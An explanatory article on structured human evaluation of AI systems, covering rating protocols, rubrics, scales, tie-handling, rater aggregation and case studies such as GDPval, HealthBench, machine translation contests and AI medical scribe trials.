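# Structured human evaluation of advanced AI: expert panels, user studies and rating protocols

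## What is structured human evaluation of AI?

Structured human evaluation is the planned use of people to assess an AI system. In some studies, experts grade the system's work. In others, members of the public choose between its answers, or researchers measure how well people perform with and without the system. Unlike in informal testing, the organisers decide beforehand who will judge, what the judges will see and how to turn the judgements into a result.

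Suppose an AI system writes a profit-and-loss report for a band's autumn tour, and two accountants review it. The first passes it because the totals match the source spreadsheets. The second agrees that the totals are correct but fails the report because it lumps tax withheld abroad together with ordinary costs, which would make the tax hard for the client to claim back. Neither accountant made a mistake. They disagreed because nobody had told them whether to judge the report's arithmetic or its usefulness to the client.

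Each accountant is a rater, a person who judges an AI system's output under set instructions. Both are expert raters because they are qualified in the relevant field. The report is the item, the thing being judged. An item can also be a short answer or a pair of reports. The accountants lacked a rubric, a list of criteria against which a rater scores an item. A rubric for the tour report might give some points for correct totals and others for showing foreign tax on its own line, so both accountants would have had to check the totals and the tax line.

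The rubric is part of the rating protocol, the written rules for who judges which items, on what scale and with what information, and how the organisers combine the judgements. Most protocols should include blinding, which means keeping raters from knowing which system or person produced an output. Many also include adjudication, a set procedure for settling differences between raters, such as sending the tour report to a third accountant.

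A good rubric would narrow the gap between the two accountants but probably not close it. In *GDPval*, a test OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, experts judging work from their own occupation agreed with one another 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

The choice of protocol can also change how translations rank. In 2020 the organisers of WMT, a machine translation contest, ranked the competing systems with the help of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark individual errors in the top systems' output, with whole documents in view. The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order and clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine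 Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives one reason to expect such differences, which is that a rater who sees a single sentence cannot catch an error that is apparent only from the surrounding sentences.

### Why an answer key is not enough

Many AI benchmarks need no human raters. A model might have to name the capital of France or write a program that passes a set of checks, and a script compares the output with the answer key. This scoring is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. It works because the task is closed-ended, meaning that the test's makers can specify what counts as correct before they see any answers.

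Nobody can write such a key for the tour report. A competent accountant could lay it out in several acceptable ways, and a report that matched a model answer almost word for word could still be useless because of one wrong figure. Researchers have tried to extend the idea of a key with measures such as BLEU, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, acknowledges that these measures are inexpensive and repeatable but finds that similarity to a reference does not reliably indicate factual correctness, sound reasoning or usefulness.

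The professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues collected are very different from multiple-choice questions. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one. Some include more than a dozen reference files, and the finished product may be a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a video. Experts grading this work often considered its structure, style and relevance as well as its correctness. Because such grading is hard to automate, the team made expert comparison its main measure.

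Unlike a script with an answer key, human raters can read the context of a request, notice that the tone is wrong for the audience, and accept two quite different answers as equally good. They can also give reasons for their judgments. The experts in OpenAI's test justified their choices in writing, and the researchers learned from those notes that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Developers can act on these reasons in ways they cannot act on a score alone.

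An automated judge, which falls between an answer key and a human rater, is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. Researchers need to check its verdicts against human ones. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, used the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare an expert's work with an AI system's. The model received the task, its rubric, the source evidence and both pieces of work with the makers' identities masked, then chose the better piece or called a tie.

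### Three designs and their questions

Researchers convene expert panels to judge whether work is good by professional standards. Patwardhan and colleagues used one to evaluate work on 220 tasks. Each expert received a request, its accompanying files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was slightly imperfect because text from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

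In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two outputs is better, and a system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven systems in that 2025 test, won or tied against the human professional's work 47.6% of the time. If the researchers had counted each tie as half a win, or left ties out, the same judgements would have produced a lower figure, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

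A company choosing between two versions of a writing assistant wants to know which output people prefer. It can show users or members of the public two answers to the same request and ask them to pick one, or have them score each answer on a scale. Formal expertise matters less for this. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, end users may be the better raters when the aim is to measure satisfaction or practical helpfulness, but crowd workers are poor raters of anything that takes specialist knowledge.

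Preference is weak evidence of accuracy, because people tend to believe statements that are easy to read. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply this finding from psychology to language models, whose output is nearly always easy to read. They warn that researchers who rely on such impressions may conclude that a model is as factually thorough as a doctor. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used impression-based scales to judge factual correctness and completeness.

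In a user study, people work with an AI system while researchers measure their behaviour, performance or experience. This shows what happens when people use the system, which grades and preferences do not. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment with software menus that shows why measurement is necessary. Participants said they preferred a two-level menu, but they were much faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Similarly, users could praise an AI assistant's email drafts even if the drafts save them no time.

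An uplift study is a user study, usually randomised, that estimates how much access to an AI system changes people's performance. Some participants get the system, and the others work under a control condition, which specifies what they may use instead, such as internet search alone. The estimate depends heavily on the control condition, since a system that helps people who would otherwise have nothing may add very little for people who have a search engine.

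### From the imitation game to professional work

The idea of using human judges predates most AI systems. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Rating scales came with machine translation. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, had 36 trained raters score sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on nine-point scales, without telling them the source of any sentence. All three human versions scored clearly higher. In 1992 the evaluators of a translation programme at ARPA, the American government's Advanced Research Projects Agency, had professional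 translators grade machine output as if a human translator had written it. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that they gave up this panel because few translators could spare a week or more, and those who came found it very hard to agree. Ordinary English speakers replaced them, rating how much of the information had survived and how well the English read. The programme also compared novice translators working with the software and by hand, much as uplift studies do now, but dropped this test because the scores reflected the translators' skill and the software's interface as well as the translation engine. Researchers on text generation also relied on human ratings; according to a count in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), 20 of the 26 papers on generation at a major 2018 conference reported them. Their methods were sometimes less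 careful than those of Carroll, who ran pilot studies and gave his raters a practice session. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of recent papers on creative text generation, found that none of the researchers had tried out their evaluation set-ups beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 test again used a panel of professionals, this time to grade work from dozens of occupations.

### Reliability and validity

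Reliability is how consistent judgements are across raters or occasions. Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. The two accountants had a reliability problem because they reached different verdicts on the same report. Organisers can see such disagreement in their data and measure it with statistics. Poor validity can go unnoticed because raters may agree perfectly on scores that measure the wrong thing.

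Suppose a Russian manual tells engineers never to open a valve while the pump is running, and a machine translates this as "Always open the valve while the pump is running." Ten people who know no Russian all rate the translation as good because the English is clear and grammatical. Their reliability is perfect, but they are wrong, and adding more raters who know no Russian would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

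Carroll designed his experiment around this possibility. Raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility without seeing the original. They then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much new information it gave them. The top score on this second scale meant that the original reversed the meaning of the translation, as the Russian sentence about the valve would. The two scales diverged on only a few sentences, probably because the machine translations of 1966 were clumsy, and a sentence garbled enough to be wrong usually read badly too.

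Fluent systems have weakened that link. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, point out that newer models often make errors in content, which a quick reader may miss. They showed online workers short stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers who saw text from GPT-3, then a leading model, were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a sample of 150 explanations, workers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. The ratings were also unreliable, with agreement between workers close to zero. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others thought they suggested a machine.

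Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) summarises the US professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores. On the associated argument-based view, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A satisfaction rating can therefore be valid evidence that users found an answer helpful without being valid evidence that the answer was true. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A verdict of "success" may mean that the agent handled the task, respected the policy it was given, or was right to commit to an action, and an evaluator may judge one of these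 well and another badly.

Modern versions of Turing's game have both problems. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the persona. When Llama 3.1 used the same type of persona, undergraduates picked it as the human 45% of the time, and paid online participants did so 65% of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one of their participants mistook the machine for the human. They called it premature to claim that language models pass the test, but they also used an older model, so the stricter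 rules may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers also disagree on what a pass would measure. Temtsin and colleagues treat it as evidence of human-like intelligence. Jones and Bergen leave that question open and interpret their result more narrowly, as a measure of whether a system can pose as a person without being noticed. They had some reason for caution, since their participants justified their verdicts by style and conversational flow far more often than by knowledge or reasoning. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a language model passed in Finnish, assumes that the outcome of a Turing test never depends on the model alone.

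## How does a rating protocol turn judgements into a score?

A rating protocol is a series of choices, from the question raters answer to the rule for combining their answers. Any of these choices can change the final score.

### The question

Raters can easily disagree about a question such as "Is this a good report?", as the two accountants did over the band's tour. They have less room to disagree about a more specific question, such as "Could the client reclaim the foreign tax using this report as it stands?"

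Raters also need to be able to answer the question from the material they are shown. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge short texts that four language models had written for a simulated workplace assistant. One criterion was honesty, which the researchers defined as a mix of correctness, relevance, completeness and faithfulness to the source page. In interviews afterwards, 45% of participants said they had found it hard to tell whether a text was honest. One reason was that they took honesty to depend on the author's intentions, which they could not know. Participants also struggled to distinguish readability from fluency, although the researchers had given them definitions of both.

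Even simple questions leave some cases unclear. Elangovan and colleagues borrow the example of workers who must answer "Is there a dog in this image?" The workers want to know whether the dog has to be real, whether half a dog counts and how to answer if the animal is a wolf. Elangovan and colleagues describe a remedy in which workers first pick out ambiguous images, and the organisers add a few of these, with answers, to the instructions before labelling begins.

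### The scale

On a numbered scale, a rater gives each item a score, such as 4 out of 5. The scores give some idea of how much better one report is than another, but raters use the scale differently. One accountant's 3 may be another's 4, and a rater may see the step from 2 to 3 as bigger than the step from 4 to 5, although an average treats them as equal. Raters can also be inconsistent over time. In research on recommendation systems that Elangovan and colleagues cite, 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same thing again after a short interval. Users were more consistent at the extremes than in the middle, so numbered scales are least reliable for systems that are neither very good nor very bad.

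Yes/no criteria, such as whether the tour report shows foreign tax on its own line, avoid some of this. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, such judgements can improve agreement when the distinction is sharp, but they lose nuance. In a study by Popp and colleagues, two of the five people who used a yes/no format wanted extra options, such as "partly true". Organisers also have to decide how many points each yes is worth. If correct totals and tidy headings earn one point each, a tidy report with a wrong total can score as high as an untidy one with the correct total.

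Yes/no judgements work well for checking facts in long texts. To measure how complete a summary is, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a reference summary into single facts and having raters check whether the summary being rated contains each one. Software then adds up the answers. Raters cannot judge coherence this way, because it depends on how the facts fit together.

In a pairwise comparison, the accountant judges two reports against each other and needs no other standard. This helps raters who find it hard to give absolute scores. But the result doesn't show how much better the winning report is, and a report can win even if both are useless. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 28 for eight texts to 4,950 for 100. In a study by Popp and colleagues, people who compared all 28 pairs took 61 minutes on average, while those who scored the eight texts one at a time took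 26. Some of those comparing pairs found the texts so repetitive that they began to skim.

Ranking several items at once yields many comparisons, but few people could confidently rank ten long reports. Best–worst scaling is an easier version in which the rater sees four items and picks only the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the order of the middle two. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual scoring rule, which is to take the number of times an item was picked as best, subtract the number of times it was picked as worst, and divide by the number of sets it appeared in. An item that appears in eight sets and is picked as best in five and worst in one scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is relative, so a mediocre report will do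 well if the other reports in its sets are poor.

Raters can also highlight individual errors and label the severity of each. The organisers then convert the labelled errors into a score using fixed weights. Developers learn where a system failed as well as how badly. However, a rater who finds no errors in two reports cannot record that one is clearer.

### What happens when only the scale changes

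*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied only the range of the rating scale. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could all use fractions, so 3.7 out of 5 was equivalent to 74 out of 100, and in principle the range should have made no difference.

Changing the rating scale made very little difference for the students as a group. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the student panel scored between 0.941 and 0.957 on all three scales. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average varied more, from 0.853 on the 0–5 scale to 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Some models' scores were also inconsistent when the range changed, especially on open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions,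 the agreement among one small model's three sets of scores was only 0.479.

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall for matching models' scores to people's. Their study is a weak basis for a general rule, because the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is slight, each of the six benchmarks supplied only 25 items, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. The results still give organisers good reason not to convert scores from one range to another and treat them as equivalent.

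Popp and colleagues compared four ways of rating the same eight texts and also collected spoken and written comments. Five people used a five-point scale, five compared pairs, five did best–worst scaling and five gave yes/no answers. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last overall under every method. Llama 2 came second under three methods, but Luminous Base came second when people compared pairs. Because each method had a different group of only five people, that difference could easily be chance.

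Averaging the ratings had a clearer effect. The researchers deliberately included a good and a bad text from each model. Under three of the four methods, Luminous Base wrote the highest-rated text, while GPT-4's two texts were middling. GPT-4 had the highest average because neither of its texts was bad. Someone looking for the model with the best single text could have drawn a different conclusion from the same ratings.

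### How machine translation came to mark errors

Machine translation researchers have tried most of these scales. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the changes at the WMT contest, which began in 2006 with separate scores for meaning and fluency, switched to rankings in 2008 and adopted a 0–100 score in 2017. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, professional translators marked errors using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The researchers deducted 1 point for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

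The raters changed along with the method, so error marking alone may not explain the new ranking. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professional translators use the same 0–6 scale. Without marking any errors, the professionals put every human translation above every machine translation, just as the MQM raters did. The crowd workers ranked one of the human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. Their average scores for the ten English-to-German versions all fell within half a point of one another, while the professionals' averages spread over almost two points. Expertise probably explains much of the difference, although each passage also had three ratings from professionals and only one from a crowd worker.

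MQM is slow and needs trained specialists, so researchers looked for a cheaper method. In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes raters look closely before they choose a number. The direct score also avoids a flaw in the MQM formula, which gives a passage with two major errors −10 but the same passage printed twice −20, although the translation is no worse.

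Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations, one of them human, using an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each put pairs of translations in the same order as that campaign 94.9% of the time. ESA raters typically took 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM. The new MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per passage, whereas the earlier ones had marked 3.37. An error count is therefore hard to interpret without information about how strict the raters were, even when the rankings agree.

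WMT adopted ESA in 2024. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested showing several translations of the same document on one screen. With three at a time, professional translators took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. The translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less careful reading. The human translation rose from fifth place to third. WMT (2026) planned to use a contrastive form of ESA for that year's human ratings.

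*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes RATE, another recent protocol, which has five levels of severity and scores accuracy and fluency separately. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that system rankings are inconsistent across protocols. Translation researchers have held contests for two decades but still have no scale that settles the order of closely matched systems.

### Instructions, blinding and attention checks

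Good instructions include anchors, which are short descriptions of what each score means. In Zouhar and colleagues' protocol, a score of 45–60% means that the main ideas come across but the translation needs substantial revision. The researchers tested this part of their design separately by adding anchors, five-point steps, colours and an interactive tutorial to ordinary ESA. The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, though raters took about a tenth longer. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, it is unclear how much the tutorial contributed. Practice items are still useful because organisers can see which instructions people misread before the scores count.

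Freitag and colleagues hid the identities of the systems and shuffled the systems and documents differently for each rater. Every rater also judged all ten versions of a document, so a harsh rater marked all ten harshly. In pairwise comparisons, the labels also need shuffling. Elangovan and colleagues warn that if "answer A" always comes from the same model, first impressions can influence the rest of the evaluation. Position can still influence a single judgement, but shuffling spreads that influence across the systems.

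An attention check is an item with a known answer that shows whether a rater is reading carefully. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, so that one sentence ended with "the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters scored the original above the spoilt version 86% of the time but highlighted the nonsense only 56% of the time. MQM raters highlighted it 76% of the time. The same rater could pass or fail depending on whether the organisers checked the score or the highlighting. Organisers should set the pass mark before seeing the results, because otherwise they could exclude raters in a way that favours a particular system.

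### Ties

Some scales produce many more ties than others. In the earlier MQM campaign, 30.8% of the translations had no marked errors and so shared a perfect score, while only 5.2% received 100 on a 0–100 scale. In pairwise comparisons, raters may declare a tie, and the organisers must decide how to score it.

Suppose experts compare an AI system's reports with an accountant's 100 times. The system wins 30 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50.

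| Treatment of ties | AI system | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins and ties together | 50% | 70% |
| Count each tie as half a win | 40% | 60% |
| Leave ties out | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The accountant won far more often than the system, although the system's 50% looks like parity. The two figures in the first row add up to 120% because each tie counts for both sides. OpenAI's headline result for GDPval was also a win-or-tie figure. Counting each tie as half a win makes the two shares add up to 100%. Leaving ties out does too, but it can exaggerate a small difference. If 90 of 100 comparisons were ties and the system won eight of the other ten, its win rate would be 80% without ties and 53% with each tie counted as half a win.

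Organisers can forbid ties, but raters who see no difference must still pick an answer. If they pick at random, the result will on average match the half-win rule, but if they lean towards the longer answer, the result will favour systems that write longer answers. The clearest course is to allow ties and publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

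### From pairwise results to a ranking

A win rate also depends on the opponents. A system that faces only weak rivals can win more often than a better system that faces strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating each system's strength as a positive number. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the model predicts that A will win a share *a* / (*a* + *b*) of their comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

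Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to 1. B's strength is then 60/40, or 1.5, and A's is 70/30 times that, or 3.5. The model predicts that A will beat C in 3.5 / (3.5 + 1) of their comparisons, about 78%, although nobody has compared the two. Public leaderboards can use such models to rank many systems when each voter sees only two. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) applies the model to texts rather than AI systems, using people's comparisons of texts about immigration to give each text a score for fear.

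Suppose the organisers do compare A with C, and A wins only 55 times out of 100. Chance could explain a few points of difference, but probably not 23. A still beats both rivals, so the order A, B, C holds, but a single strength for each system no longer describes the results well. If A won only 40 times, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, so no single ranking could agree with all three results.

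A circle can arise even when everyone judges well. Suppose one accountant cares most about arithmetic and ranks the systems A, B, C, a second cares most about tax and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares most about layout and ranks them C, A, B. Each accountant is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Separate rankings for arithmetic, tax and layout would be more useful to a client than one overall list. A circle can also arise because different pairs of systems faced different tasks or different raters, so organisers should check for that first.

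The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so organisers need a rule for them here too. Zouhar and colleagues prefer to rank systems by their average scores, because a strength inferred by a model is harder to interpret. But averages are fair only if the systems are rated on comparable items. WMT (2026) planned to sample weaker systems less and less as its evaluation went on, so the organisers would need to make sure that the items sampled for those systems were not easier.

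### Combining the raters

When several people judge the same item, majority vote is the simplest way to combine yes/no answers. If two accountants pass the tour report and one fails it, the report passes. Every vote counts equally, whether it comes from a tax specialist or from someone who passes everything.

Averaging suits numbered scores and preserves more information about degree, but it can hide disagreement. A report scored 5, 5 and 1 has the same average as one scored 4, 4 and 3, although the first may contain an error that only one rater noticed. Averages are also less reliable when lenient and harsh raters judge different items. WMT's organisers have therefore standardised scores by measuring each one against that rater's own average and spread. This adjustment can change the winner. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English results that Freitag and colleagues reproduce, DeepMind's system had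 the highest raw average but fell to sixth after standardisation, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. Their raw averages were only half a point apart on a 100-point scale.

Other methods give more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It needs no answer key. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and uses these answers to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

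Suppose the model estimates that one accountant is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, both on reports that should pass and on reports that should fail. The first fails the tour report and the other two pass it, so it passes by majority vote. But if passing and failing were equally likely beforehand and the accountants make their mistakes independently, there is about an 89% chance that it should fail. The model can also estimate how often each rater wrongly passes a report separately from how often they wrongly fail one. A rater who passes nearly everything provides little evidence with a "pass" but may provide a lot with a "fail".

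The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters do not tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a Russian speaker joined the ten people who approved the fluent but dangerous translation of the pump manual, and rejected it. If the same split occurred on many items, the model would probably estimate that the Russian speaker was the unreliable one, because the other ten agreed with one another. Organisers can guard against this by including some items whose answers they have checked independently.

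## How are expert panels chosen and run?

None of the ten people who approved the mistranslated pump manual could read Russian, so a better voting rule would not have helped. Organisers convene expert panels to get that kind of knowledge. Experts can write the tasks that an AI system attempts, write the criteria for judging its work, grade the work themselves, or reach a collective verdict on a larger question, such as whether a hospital should adopt the system.

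"Evaluated by experts" can describe any of these jobs, and they need different safeguards. An accountant who writes a task about a band's tour should show it to colleagues, who may notice that the currency is missing from the request, but one who grades the finished reports should usually decide on a grade before hearing anyone else's opinion.

### Writing the tasks: GDPval

OpenAI used experts both to write GDPval's tasks and to grade the results. Patwardhan and colleagues first chose the occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital occupations in each sector with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance and frequency. The final 44 occupations included lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. The researchers left out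 manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software or on talking to other people, so the scores don't measure performance on those.

The team then recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct approaches. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. About one applicant in ten was accepted, and the experts had an average of 14 years of experience. Each occupation had at least five experts, most of them based in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

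The people who passed this selection were probably more accomplished than the average member of their profession, so a system that lost to them might still beat an ordinary worker. The panel's idea of good nursing or legal work also came mainly from three English-speaking countries.

Each writer had to get a practice task approved by an experienced reviewer before contributing real ones. OpenAI's models screened the real tasks for problems such as missing files or work that looked too easy. A general reviewer then checked that each task met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A final reviewer worked with the writer until the task was ready. Each of the 1,320 tasks received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. In one task, a concierge at a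 private golf club in Hawaii has to produce an illustrated guide to managing reservations for people who want to stay there while they buy or build a home.

This reviewing produced clear requests, and experts rated 89% of the 220 tasks in the public set as well specified. Requests at work are often vaguer. To test the effect, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval scores therefore probably overstate how well a system would handle vague requests at work.

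### Grading the work

The researchers recruited additional professionals for the blind grading of the 220 public tasks, five from each occupation. None of the paper's authors served as a grader. The team removed the systems' names from the filenames but did not change the writing style. Changing the style would have hidden more clues to each output's source, but the experts would then have been grading something the system had not produced.

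Each system attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per system. The repeated attempts were necessary because a system can produce a sound spreadsheet on one try and a broken one on the next. Using three graders made the result less dependent on one person's taste.

Graders decided how many tasks to complete in a session, and the researchers did not randomise the order of the items. If people grade more harshly when they are tired, a system whose work tended to come up late in a session could have lost points for that reason alone.

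A system's work can also lose a comparison and still be good enough for a client to use. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to examine GPT-5's losing work. In about 3% of their ratings, these experts called the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. In about another 26%, they called it bad and unfit for use. In 23%, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version. In most of the rest, roughly half the total, they judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. For a firm deciding whether to use the system, the 3% may matter more than the win rate, because one piece of dangerous advice can cost more than many adequate reports save.

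### GDPval scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first in 2025 with a 47.6% share of wins and ties, but that figure is now out of date. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues describes the same method of expert comparison and reports roughly 74% for the best system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

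The table with these April scores labels them "wins or ties" but does not specify who or what graded them. OpenAI also has an automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with one another. If OpenAI used it for some of the later scores, the change of grader could explain part of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%, but probably not most of it, since the poster also shows a large gain over the 2025 result.

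In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with results from GDPval v2, a harder internal follow-up to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. The new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That could be a rise from 40% to 46.2% or from 90% to 96.2%, so the gain doesn't show how the model compares with a professional.

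When a system wins or ties most of its comparisons with people, the original test is also less able to distinguish it from a better one. Patwardhan and colleagues suggested replacing the human work with work from stronger AI systems. This would keep the test useful for ranking systems, but it would no longer measure how those systems compare with professionals.

### Writing the criteria: HealthBench

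When experts grade answers themselves, each new system takes more of their time. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, and had them put much of their work into grading criteria instead. A language model can apply these criteria to any number of new answers.

Some criteria apply to only one conversation, while others, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care, apply to many. The automated judge takes the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and marks whether the answer meets it. After this has been repeated for every criterion, software compares the points earned with the points available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this method to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. It applied 41,180 criteria, typically 12 per summary, with a separate request to GPT-4.1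 for each. About 70% of the criteria described something the summary should contain, and the rest something it should avoid.

The final score reflects the physicians' judgement only if the grading model applies their criteria as they would. HealthBench includes data for checking this. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 186 of the physicians judged whether criteria were met, making 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases. They disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases, so no automated judge could match them all.

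These checks cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, but 85% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* were specific to one conversation. Good results on the shared criteria are only indirect evidence about the others, because a judge that reliably recognises an emergency referral may be less reliable on a detail about one patient's medicines.

Organisers can also check whether the criteria capture what experts value. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, a system that writes medical notes. For each case, a clinician read the visit transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria for what the system should produce, and a second clinician independently repeated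 the process. A rubric that scored the worst note above the best would need revision.

The clinicians took a median of 18 minutes per case and were fairly confident in their rubrics. They found it hardest to write criteria that separated the best note from the worst when the differences were subtle, and they could not easily turn some kinds of clinical reasoning into criteria. This is a general limit of having experts write criteria. A physician grading a note can react to an unforeseen problem, but an automated judge with a fixed rubric will usually overlook it.

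### Grading on standard cases: AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. Ashok Reddy and colleagues tested 11 of these tools for the US Veterans Health Administration and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors as patients. Every tool worked from the same recordings, so none had the advantage of easier patients.

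UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 18 clinicians also wrote notes from the recordings, and that 30 blinded raters scored the notes. Each visit had three human notes and 11 AI notes, and NEJM Clinician adds that six raters scored each note, so the study produced about 420 scores. Raters used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a 50-point scale that covers ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

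The human notes scored higher on average in all five cases. The widest gap was in a visit about back pain, where people averaged 43.8 points and the AI tools 20.3. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that another recording had speech through a mask and two had non-English accents. The researchers could make conditions difficult on purpose, which they could not easily do with real patients. But with only five visits, they could not separate the effect of noise from that of the patient's complaint.

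In two other studies, by contrast, AI notes did somewhat better overall. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues had specialists write notes for 97 recorded visits and compared them with notes from an AI scribe made by Suki AI. Two expert reviewers scored each note. Overall, reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the specialist's 39%. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, although the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy.

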